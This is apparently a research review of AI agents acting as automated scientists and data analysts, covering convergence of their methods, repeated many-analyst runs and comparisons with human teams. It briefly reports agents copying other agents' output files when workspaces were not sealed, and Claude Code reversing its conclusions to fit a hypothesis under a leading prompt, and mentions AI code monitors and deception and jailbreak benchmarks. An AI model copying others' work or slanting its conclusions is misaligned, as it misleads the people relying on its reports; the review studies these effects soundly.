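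To measure the agents' tendency to settle on similar ideas unless each received its own vague research direction, the team had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), ensembles or data filtering. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution over the families:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₁ log₂ *p*₁₁)

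Each *p* is the share of active agents working in one family, and an empty family adds nothing. If all nine agents are doing self-training, the entropy is 0 bits. If each is in a different family, it is about 3.2 bits. If five are in one family, two in another, and the remaining two each in their own, it is about 1.7 bits. Without assigned directions, the entropy fell quickly, and the team of nine improved more slowly and finished lower than a team with assigned directions.

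This compares only one team with another, so luck could explain part of the difference. The agents could also read each other's findings, so some of the convergence may have come from copying. But in a smaller test during development, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before there were any results to copy, and those ideas were also heavily weighted towards directions such as self-training. This suggests that the model tends towards certain methods by default.

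### The ten-failures study

In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception. People made nearly every choice listed in the table above. They accepted a benchmark only after inspecting about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers, and they fixed the scoring rules, the target models, the geometric mean and the capability check. The agents chose the training objective, the training data and its settings, and what to try next.

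The human choices still had a large effect on the outcome. When a team worked against only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. The same method achieved only 2.0% on one related benchmark and made performance worse on another (−11.9%).

The agents mostly settled on one kind of method for each failure. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which the agents had all read in the same survey. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote the survey before each run, and all five research agents could read and extend it. The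 research agents also had the same weights, so the study can't show whether the shared reading or the shared weights made them converge.

People may converge as well. The best human proposal for deception and the best agent's method shared the idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. But this is only one pair, and the human researchers could use AI assistants to find papers.

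Convergence did not appear to hurt performance. Across the ten failures, the diversity of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the best score kept rising. On its own this is weak evidence, because a best-so-far score cannot fall. A separate experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) is more informative. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared human idea and seven with five human ideas, a different one for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more variety than the teams with one, at 1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant.

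This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where separate directions helped. But the tasks differ, and variety in the jailbreak experiment lasted too briefly to show much about the effect of keeping a search broad throughout. Forcing novelty gave mixed results. When a judge model blocked unsurprising proposals, benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. In open-ended audits, the resulting method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

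### One model in several roles

In the ten-failures study, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that approved the researchers' code. It also wrote the taxonomy that Chen and colleagues used to measure how varied the methods were, and decided whether suspected cheating was real. Other Claude models filled most of the remaining roles that required judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the literature surveys and ran and graded the audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the conversation.

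How much this matters depends on the role. The code monitor needed little judgment because it enforced three specific bans, including one on using benchmark data. Sorting methods into families requires much more judgment. If Claude groups two approaches as variants of one idea, the measured diversity falls, whereas another model might separate them. The audits carry the greatest risk for the main results. If Claude agents and Claude judges use similar criteria for a safe answer, a method could score well partly because its answers fit Claude's criteria. The benchmarks reduce this risk somewhat, since people chose them and several use fixed scoring rules.

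Gringras had the same problem with a different pair of roles, because Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work of building the test software and was also one of the six models tested. Leaving out its results changed the largest effect from −7.3 to −5.6 points, and two small effects were no longer statistically significant. But Opus's choices about prompt formats and how to read the models' answers remain in the code that tested the other five models. Gringras therefore asks an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model.

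### Convergence of ideas and convergence of analysis

Both AAR studies measured how similar the agents' *ideas* were. People had already fixed the scoring, so neither study could show whether the agents would analyse an experiment in the same way. The entropy over method families, whether low or high, therefore doesn't measure how correlated the studies' errors are. How much AI analysts differ when they make the analytic choices themselves has to be measured separately.

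The finding that breadth did not improve performance is similarly limited. A search for a good training method needs only one success, so it loses little if all the agents pursue the same productive approach. But an estimate of how much a method reduces deception relies on errors cancelling across studies.

The direct test would be to give one alignment question to executors from several model families and have each design, run and analyse its own experiment. A search of arXiv found no such study, although a wider search might. The nearest result, in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), comes from changing the model in a single role. Gemini and Claude each generated training examples of an agent using tools, from identical instructions and tasks. Models trained on Gemini's examples leaked information in 15.5% of tests, compared with 11.0% after training on Claude's and a baseline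 of 4.6%. A similar gap appeared when Gemini replaced Claude as the judge. The choice of model made little difference in a test for blackmail, where both sets of examples gave rates close to zero.

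## Repeating one study many times with AI analysts

A single run of a study shows what a model chose once. Repeating the study many times with the same model shows whether it nearly always makes that choice, and giving the study to other models shows whether they choose differently. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, did this with 150 AI agents and ten years of financial data. Their results show that repetition can be informative but can also mislead.

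### How to run the repeats

Every run should get the same data, question and written instructions. For the deception study, each run could receive the target model's logged answers from before and after training and be asked how much deception fell. This tests only the executor's choices in analysis. To test its design choices as well, the commissioner would fix only the question and the target model and let each run build its own experiment. The results would then also differ because of random variation between training runs.

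The instructions must not hint at a preferred answer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, had 14 models analyse simulated data in which hospital mergers raised prices by a known amount, with 15 or 30 runs per prompt. When the prompt began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices", the estimates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models shifted together towards zero, rather than only becoming more scattered. Repeated runs under such a prompt can therefore agree closely and all be wrong.

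Each run also needs a sealed workspace. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs without one, agents found other agents' output files and copied them.

The number of repeats depends on how rare a choice the commissioner wants to catch. If a model takes one option 80% of the time, five runs will all agree about a third of the time, and ten runs about 11% of the time. If *n* runs all make the same choice, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or about 6% after 50 runs. Smaller differences between average results take more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents in which detecting a 2-point gain in the success rate took about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

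Analyses need repeating even at temperature 0. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from three vendors the same task on public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten runs per setting and 480 runs in total. Runs with identical settings sometimes gave different results even at temperature 0, and across the whole experiment the estimated slope varied in both sign and size. Most of these slopes were not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the conclusions differed less than the estimates. The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander link to small data-preparation choices, such as how to break ties when sorting records and how to handle missing values. They recommend running any such analysis several times, with models from at least two vendors. A second model from the same vendor is also worth including, to show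 whether a default belongs to one model or to the whole family.

Someone then has to record the forks each run took, preferably from its code. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), an earlier and fuller account of the same experiment, Gao and Xiao had a separate Claude agent read each analyst's code, note about 30 choices and convert the estimates to a common unit, for about $1.60 per analyst. A fixed checklist is not enough. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu used one in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), and according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit it, including a decision that changed a conclusion.

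The record should also cover analyses that an agent tried and didn't report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about a question, had each agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds, and asked it to report one. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round and moved apart as the agents chose which models to try next. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report. Someone who read only the final reports could not have told how much of the gap came from the search and how much from the choice of what to report.

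### Splitting the variance

With several runs from each of several models, the commissioner can estimate the variance of the run errors (E) and of the offsets (B), and from these the correlation *r* that limits the effective number of studies:

E = average of the variances within each model

B = variance of the models' average results − E / runs per model

The subtraction corrects for chance, which would make the averages differ a little even if the models had identical habits. Statisticians call *r* the intraclass correlation. *Business Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents in a marketplace, reports a value of 0.63 from ten runs per model. This is good for a benchmark because the ranking mostly reflects lasting differences between models. In a body of research by one executor, however, the same value would mean that any number of repeats provides less information than 1.6 independent studies.

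Each question needs its own calculation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between tasks as differences between the systems being tested, which inflates *r*. It also cautions that dropping failed runs can bias the estimate, so the commissioner should report how many runs failed. Only 3 of Gao and Xiao's 153 runs failed.

B measures only differences between the executors tested. An offset shared by all of them shifts every average equally and doesn't affect B, so the true shared error can be larger than this method shows.

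### What 150 agents did with the same trading data

Gao and Xiao used 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked alone, tested whether six properties of the market had changed, and wrote a report with its code. The experiment cost $1,558 in model fees, with $634 spent on this independent stage and the rest on two later rounds of revision.

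The table shows the results of the independent stage, in per cent a year. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates.

| Property of the market | Median change | Interquartile range | Fork | Share of variance the fork explains | Range among agents that took the same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | −0.06 | 2.43 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 16% | 1.45 to 2.73 |
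| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realized spread (the part a dealer keeps) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure of impact | 62% | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out a group of six |

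For four of the six properties, the interquartile range was more than three times the standard error a typical agent reported. An agent's standard error therefore gave little indication of how different its answer could have been.

A fork can explain most of the variance and still matter little if the estimates are close together. The choice between logarithms and raw values explains 88% of the variation in estimates for the quoted spread, but those estimates barely differ and all 150 agents found a fall. The agents disagreed much more about the realized spread, where the most influential fork explains only 14% of the variation, so standardising that choice would leave most of the disagreement. Small computational choices can also reverse the sign of an estimate. Among agents that measured efficiency by autocorrelation, the median estimate was +1.6% a year for those that ignored the sign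 of the autocorrelation and −0.6% for those that kept it.

The defaults differed sharply between the two Claude models. To measure efficiency, 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which tests whether one price change helps predict the next. All Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price swings over longer and shorter periods. Opus agents also tended to use logarithms in three of the analyses where Sonnet agents tended to use raw values.

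Gao and Xiao then ran the independent stage with OpenAI's Codex agents, 35 of which finished. On efficiency, 25 used autocorrelation and 9 used variance ratios, so they were closer to Sonnet than Opus was. Whether two models share a default therefore can't be inferred from whether they share a vendor, and the commissioner has to check each fork separately.

All 150 Claude agents estimated change by using regression to fit a trend line through the whole period. In the many-analysts study by Menkveld and colleagues, on which Gao and Xiao modelled theirs, 58% of human teams instead calculated the relative change from each period to the next.

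The instructions may explain this, rather than a default of the models. Gao and Xiao point out that their instruction sheet specified the average change per year and a test against no change, which favours a trend line. Every run used the same sheet, so more repeats can't separate the models' defaults from the effect of the wording. A second batch with a reworded sheet could separate them, and it would be cheap, because an agent's first analysis typically cost about $3.

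### One question about trading volume, two opposite answers

The volume question was whether daily trading volume had changed over time. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both answers are correct. The fund's share price rose over the decade, so investors traded fewer shares but a higher dollar value. Agents that used the same measure got almost identical results.

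| Executor | Chose dollars | Chose shares | Average result (% a year) | Variance between runs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 50 | +0.8 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10 | +4.0 | 18.3 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI Codex | 1 | 34 | −4.3 | 3.2 | 0.89 |

The averages and variances in this table are approximate, because they treat every dollar result as +6.1 and every share result as −4.6.

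Suppose one vendor's agents had written all the published papers on this question. If they were Codex agents, 34 papers would report that trading volume fell and one would report that it rose, and a reader would probably attribute the exception to an error. If they were Claude agents, 90 papers would report a rise and 60 a fall, all statistically significant, so a reader would conclude that the matter was in dispute. A review that averaged the Claude papers would report growth of about 1.8% a year, which is wrong whether volume is measured in dollars or in shares. If Opus had written every paper, four in five would report a rise.

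The Codex literature would look the most trustworthy of these because its studies nearly all agree. The Claude literature would be more useful because its studies disagree so sharply that someone would look for the cause. A small trial would not help much with Codex either. If its agents choose dollars in one run out of 35, there is about a 75% chance that they would choose shares in every run of a ten-run trial.

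The last column of the table uses a formula from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when every run has the same outcome. In the table, *p* is the share of runs that chose dollars, so the score measures how firm a default is. The paper counts consistency as part of reliability, which is reasonable for an agent that manages a database. But when an analyst has two defensible options, a high score means that its studies will almost never reveal the alternative to its default.

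A test within one model family can make repeated studies look more useful than they are. With the same numbers for Sonnet and Opus alone, B is about 4.8 and E about 23.5, so *r* is 0.17 and repeated studies by one executor could be worth up to about six independent ones. Adding Codex raises B to about 17 and lowers E to about 16.7, so *r* rises to about 0.5 and the limit falls to two. Three executors give only a rough estimate of B, and a standard 95% interval for *r* would run from about 0.2 to almost 1. But the rise in *r* makes sense, because Codex has a much firmer default than either Claude model, and in the opposite direction.

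Gao and Xiao write that much of the dispersion comes from differences between models, but their own figures for the Claude agents suggest that most of it was between runs of the same model. In the earlier account, they report how much of the variance the choice between Sonnet and Opus explains for five of the six properties. It explains 45% for the quoted spread, where the estimates hardly differ, and between 2% and 13% for the other four.

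### Peer review by AI

After the independent stage, one Sonnet reviewer and one Opus reviewer rated each report and criticised its methods, and the agent then revised its work. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure. But the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for each of the six properties, and it did not change at all for trading volume. Across the six properties, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

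Gao and Xiao attribute this to the different objections each agent received, which moved the agents in different directions. A reviewer also has no grounds to tell an agent to stop counting shares.

Miao and colleagues also found this limit. Their AI reviewer looked for errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy, and it passed 86% of 160 analyses. It passed analyses from the two opposing sides at similar rates, although they had reached different and often opposite conclusions. AI review may still be valuable for catching mistakes, and Gao and Xiao tried only one round of review with simple prompts. But review gives no additional reason to think that a set of studies has settled which analytic choices are right.

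### Agreement through imitation

In the last stage, every agent read the five reports with the highest review scores and revised its own again. This did produce agreement. Four of the five reports measured price impact trade by trade, and the fifth used the Amihud ratio, which compares the size of price changes with the amount of money traded. Of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio, 58 switched, and the interquartile range fell from 10.3 to 2.1. In the independent stage, the two measures had given medians of −2.8% and −13.0% a year. A reader who saw only the final reports would not know that 40% of the agents had started with the measure that gave the smaller figure.

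The volume question shows that the agents were copying without weighing the alternatives. Two of the five reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 agents kept their original measure. The majority answer changed from a rise in dollar volume (90 of the 150 agents) to a fall in share volume (88 agents), without any new data or argument for the change.

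Meanwhile, agents that used the same measure came to agree even more closely. Among those using dollars, the interquartile range shrank from 0.25 to 0.007. Someone who looked only at that group would think the estimate had become far more precise.

Imitation doesn't always reduce the spread. For market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, which some of the top-rated reports used. Some of these agents kept the sign of the deviations and others dropped it, and the interquartile range rose from 2.4 to 5.7.

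The agents saw reports selected by review score, so the reviewers' preferences may have shaped the outcome. An Opus reviewer might favour variance ratios, for example, since Opus agents always choose them. Gao and Xiao raise this possibility but did not test it. Something similar could happen in a laboratory where agents read earlier papers by the same model before starting work. Even with separate workspaces, those agents would share a set of examples to copy, and their agreement would partly reflect choices that happened to be made in the first few papers.

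For this reason, the spread of estimates is worth measuring only across runs that have not seen anyone else's results. Even then, a narrow spread has at least two possible causes. The question may leave little room for choice, or the executor may have a firm default. Comparing agents from a second vendor helps distinguish these causes. For the quoted spread, which the instructions defined exactly, both the Claude and the Codex agents found a fall of 6.2% a year. For volume, the Codex agents had an interquartile range of only 1.7, but most of the Claude agents reached the opposite conclusion. Gao and Xiao later replaced repeated sampling with a system in which one agent lists the forks and another judges which options are valid.

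## Comparing AI analyses with human analyses of the same data

Agents from a second vendor can reveal a default only if those agents don't share it. One way to find defaults that every model shares is to compare AI analyses with earlier human analyses of the same question and data. Two 2026 studies made such comparisons using many-analysts projects and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how varied the AI analyses were.

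### What a human benchmark adds

A human benchmark is most directly useful for finding options that some people chose and no AI run did. The distance between the AI median and the human median also gives a rough estimate of the model's shared offset relative to the middle of human practice, which repeated runs of one model can't reveal.

If the AI and human medians are 3 points apart, either or both could be wrong. A commissioner can use the comparison to decide which analytic choices to examine, but someone still has to work out which option is better, either by debating the method or by testing the options on a case with a known answer.

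### GPT-5.2 and 164 human teams

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a task that 164 finance teams had completed for Menkveld and colleagues before AI agents could do such work. The task was to estimate how much six properties of the market changed per year, using data on 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. Because a confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from sharing the data with the model, GPT-5.2 saw only the human teams' instructions, a description of the variables and a few sample lines. It wrote a script that the researchers ran on their own machines. If the script failed, the model received the error message and could revise the script, up to eight times. This produced 158 sets of results, each with one estimate per property.

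Huang and colleagues compared the human and AI estimates in two ways. First, they used the estimates as the teams and the scripts reported them. Second, they used a list of the main analytic decisions and the common options for each, which gives 1,440 specifications for market efficiency. They matched every analysis to the nearest specification and replaced its estimate with the one that specification produces. They took the human choices from a survey of the teams and used a separate GPT-5.2 call to identify the AI choices from the code.

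The table gives changes in per cent a year, with the AI figure before the human one. "Range" is the interquartile range.

| Question | Reported median | Reported range | Mapped median | Mapped range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 3.5 / −4.8 | 3.5 / 28.2 |
| Realized spread | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 9.1 / 354 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | −3.8 / −3.3 | 0.0 / 2.6 |
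| Clients' realized spread | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 2.6 / 0.5 | 6.4 / 15.4 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | −0.5 / −0.6 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 0.1 / −4.4 | 9.0 / 60,228 |

In the reported estimates, the AI range is clearly smaller for three questions, equal for one and larger for two. The phrase "markedly lower dispersion" in the paper's abstract fits the mapped estimates better, because the AI range there is smaller for all six questions.

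Mapping removes everything that isn't on the list of forks, including programming mistakes and sensible judgement. On the question about market orders (orders to trade at once at the best available price), a tenth of the GPT-5.2 runs reported growth of 120% a year or more, while nine in ten human teams reported 1% or less. After mapping, the AI range shrinks to zero, so the listed forks did not cause the extreme values. The marker for market orders exists only from November 2009, and some scripts may have counted earlier trades as having none, which would produce an enormous rise. Huang and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

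Mapping has the opposite effect on the human teams' results, raising the range for clients' trading revenue from 21% to more than 60,000% a year. Huang and colleagues suggest that teams may have adjusted their treatment of outliers until extreme estimates disappeared, and mapping undoes those adjustments. The mapped figures therefore exaggerate how much human results differ in practice, which makes them weak evidence that GPT-5.2's results are less scattered. They are still good evidence that it uses fewer specifications than people do.

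The GPT-5.2 and human medians differ mainly on complex questions, where the analyst must construct a measure. For market efficiency, clients' realized spread and clients' revenue, the reported medians are about 1 point apart, which is small compared with the spread among human teams. The mapped medians are further apart, by 8.3, 2.1 and 4.5 points. On market efficiency they have opposite signs, with a typical GPT-5.2 specification giving a rise and a typical human one a fall. Clients' share of volume needs no constructed measure, and both groups find a fall of 3% to 4% in both the reported and the mapped estimates.

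### The options GPT-5.2 never took

The largest contribution to the gap on market efficiency comes from how analysts estimated change. All 158 GPT-5.2 scripts fitted a trend line to the level of the measure. Only 36% of human teams did this, while 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. Other differences concern data handling:

| Choice, for market efficiency | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
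|---|---|---|
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Compute the measure daily | 32% | 1% |
| Remove or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Drop the start and end of the trading day | 24% | 0% |
| Leave out certain days, such as settlement weeks | 16% | 1% |

The pattern for clients' share of volume is almost the same. But GPT-5.2 doesn't have a firm default at every fork. When measuring volume, 70% of human teams counted contracts and 30% used euros, while the GPT-5.2 runs split almost evenly between the two.

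Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three older OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In slides from June 2026, they describe the choices of all four models as a shared empirical style. That description is accurate for data handling, since none of the 620 runs treated outliers and only 7 computed market efficiency daily. The trend line is a weaker default in the older models. In the pooled table, 169 of their runs (about 37%) averaged relative changes, which GPT-5.2 never did. A default can evidently become much stronger from one version to the next, so a commissioner who changes models needs to check it again.

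All 150 Claude agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment also fitted a trend, so the habit is not limited to one vendor's models. The agents' instruction sheet may have encouraged it. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.2, because the human teams had the same task description and most of them still chose relative changes. However, only GPT-5.2 was told to process the files month by month and not to combine them, which may have discouraged some designs. The model also never saw the data, so it could not notice a strange value and decide to remove it.

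O’Donovan (2026) asks, in discussion slides on *AI “Errors”*, whether the study found a problem with language models or with the prompt. O’Donovan proposes giving the model a checklist that requires it to discuss outliers, sampling frequency and settlement weeks, or asking it for several plausible approaches. If the model then raised the options it had missed, the default would be easy to change.

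### Whether a departure from human practice is a mistake

Huang and colleagues call any systematic difference between AI and human results an "AI error", but they take no position on whether these differences are mistakes. In a web summary of the paper, Menkveld (2026) says that treating humans as the gold standard "can be debated".

At least one AI error improves on human practice. Some human teams averaged relative changes from day to day, which can badly distort a trend. A measure that alternates between 1 and 2 has no trend, but its relative changes alternate between +100% and −50%, so they average +25% a day. In the mapped estimates, the human results based on daily sampling have a long tail of huge falls for market efficiency and a long tail of huge rises for clients' share of volume. GPT-5.2 never uses relative changes, so its results have neither tail. Menkveld calls this a benevolent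 error because it undoes a bias.

The missing outlier treatment is harder to judge, because some human teams may have removed data errors and others may have removed real events they found inconvenient. O'Donovan suggests separating clear mistakes, such as wrong units, from defensible choices that differ from the most common human one, but comparing AI analyses with human ones isn't enough to tell which kind a difference is.

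O'Donovan also objects to comparing repeated runs of one model with many different people. Repeated runs resemble one judge sentencing the same case on different days, whereas the human teams resemble different judges. The design therefore accounts for part of the narrower AI range. A fairer comparison would use one run from each of many models, or many attempts by one human team. This objection doesn't affect the list of options that GPT-5.2 never took, and it makes the shift in the medians more important than the narrow range.

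The comparison also depends on which human teams are included. When Huang and colleagues kept only the teams in the top quarter for research record, reproducible code and peer-review ratings, eight remained. Their mapped medians are close to those of the full group, so weak human analysts probably don't explain the gap. But their ranges are far narrower. On the two realized-spread questions, the eight teams have ranges of 2.1 and 3.4, compared with 9.1 and 6.4 for GPT-5.2. Eight teams is a small sample, but good human analysts may agree with each other more than the full comparison suggests. O'Donovan notes that four stages of peer review in the original project cut the range of human results by 47%, whereas AI review barely changed the range among Gao and Xiao's agents.

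### Claude Code and Codex on the immigration data

The second study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), found much more variety. It used the data from Breznau and colleagues' project on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The researchers ran Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each. In every run, the agent wrote a plan before analysing anything, then carried it out and chose a verdict. For most comparisons, the researchers used 20 of the 73 human teams, chosen at random.

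| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications run in total | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Significant fall in support | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| Significant rise in support | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Median similarity to each other | about 0.45 | 0.70 | about 0.45 |
| Median similarity to human specifications | about 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

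Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code, with about three times as many specifications, exceeded it. Both agents' estimates were also close to the human ones, and for support on jobs, unemployment and income differences, the distribution of each agent's estimates was statistically indistinguishable from the human distribution. Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3 of its 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams.

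The number of specifications is a poor measure of diversity, though, because an agent can run many versions of one idea. The similarity scores in the table account for this by using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of choices that two specifications share by the number that appear in either. If one specification contains choices A, B and C and another contains B, C and D, they share two of four choices, so the index is 0.5. By this measure, two Codex specifications are typically much more alike than two human ones. Codex therefore matched the human teams in the number of specifications but varied its methods less.

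The agents also share some defaults with each other. Their specifications had a median similarity of 0.55, higher than either agent's similarity to human specifications. Of 174 possible choices, 32 appear in human specifications but in neither agent's, such as including six particular Eastern European countries in the sample. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 rich countries as the study that started the debate. The prompt asked for a focus on "advanced welfare-state democracies", which may have caused some of this narrowing. Every specification from both agents controlled for GDP per person, but only 8% of human specifications did.

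The only outcome on which both agents' estimates differed significantly from human estimates was a composite scale, which combines answers about several policies into one score. Both differed in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents build the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while human teams choose different sets for theoretical reasons. If so, agents from different vendors share this default, and adding Codex runs to a set of Claude Code runs would not have exposed it.

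The similarity figures depend on how Alizadeh and colleagues identified the choices. They used the original project's codes for human teams and pattern-matching on the output files for both agents. They describe the results as approximations, and some are clearly wrong. In Claude Code's plans, the main specification was a model with two immigration measures side by side, but no such model appears in the coded data for its analyses. The coding also assigns 61% of Claude Code's specifications to runs that supported the hypothesis, while a reading of the conclusions by hand puts 2 of the 20 runs in that category. Some of the similarity between the agents could therefore come from errors in the coding method used for both. The composite-scale result doesn't have this problem, because it compares the estimates themselves.

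Close agreement on estimates for one question also offers limited reassurance about others. Fifteen choices that Breznau and colleagues had found influential explain only 4% of the variation in human estimates on this question. In Gao and Xiao's trading data, by contrast, a single analytic choice explained 95% of the variation in estimates of volume. When the listed choices hardly affect the result, an analyst with unusual habits will still get an estimate close to everyone else's, but the same habits could distort the result much more on another question.

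Summary figures can also hide differences in how answers are distributed. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), which used the older data on referees and red cards, found that 86% of agent analyses and 76% of human ones answered yes. But the agents' answers formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while human answers spread more evenly between them.

### Telling the agent what to believe or what to find

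Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt in two ways. In one version, they told the agent it was a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favours tougher immigration laws. Both agents changed some of their methods, Claude Code mostly by adding countries and Codex by adding controls for country and year. But each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, and neutral teams averaged −0.001.

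This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, who gave agents opposing beliefs about the same immigration question and reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. Their agents had less freedom in some respects, since according to *ForkSCOPE* the example specifications varied along seven choices fixed in advance. The results more likely differ because each of Miao's agents reported one model out of 100, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the results a run delivered. A belief that influences which result an agent picks would barely affect such an average.

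The other version of the prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. The estimates hardly changed, and the share that showed a significant fall in support rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. Codex went from 3 supporting verdicts to 5. Claude Code was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence of hidden intent, but a reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed a nearly complete reversal of the conclusions.

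Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans with the neutral prompt, but in only 8 of 20 with the confirming prompt. This probably explains at most part of the reversal. None of the 11 neutral-prompt runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, whereas at least 6 of the 8 confirming-prompt runs with a rule did, because 18 of the 20 runs supported it and only 12 had no rule. A rule that the agent writes for itself evidently gives little protection against a leading prompt. The commissioner can instead fix the rule before the study begins and have a script apply it to all the estimates.

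In the deception study, a developer might ask an agent to "confirm that the training reduced deception". An agent that responds like Claude Code could report both the 16-point fall and the zero effect correctly, then conclude in its summary that the training worked.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies counted different things. GPT-5.2 gave one estimate per question, so Huang and colleagues saw only the specification that the model put first, while Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification that an agent ran. An agent that always used the same main specification and added 50 varied checks would be completely uniform by the first measure and more diverse than a human team by the second.

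The prompts also differed in how much variety they encouraged. Huang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to propose "a statistical measure" for each hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents they were taking part in a many-analysts study, which examines how analytical choices change results, and required each plan to include sensitivity analyses.

The AI systems also worked under different conditions. GPT-5.2 wrote scripts without seeing the data and revised them only when they failed or gave unusable output. Claude Code and Codex could inspect the data, look at their results and search the web. Web access could have brought their results closer to the human ones, because the original project and its findings are public. The prompt prohibited the use of published results but also mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have moved the verdicts towards the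 human majority. GPT-5.2 had no web access, and it could not complete paragraphs from the original paper when Huang and colleagues gave it the first halves. This makes copying less likely, but the model may still have seen the paper.

The models, data and field also differed. Nobody has run either set of models under the other study's conditions, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

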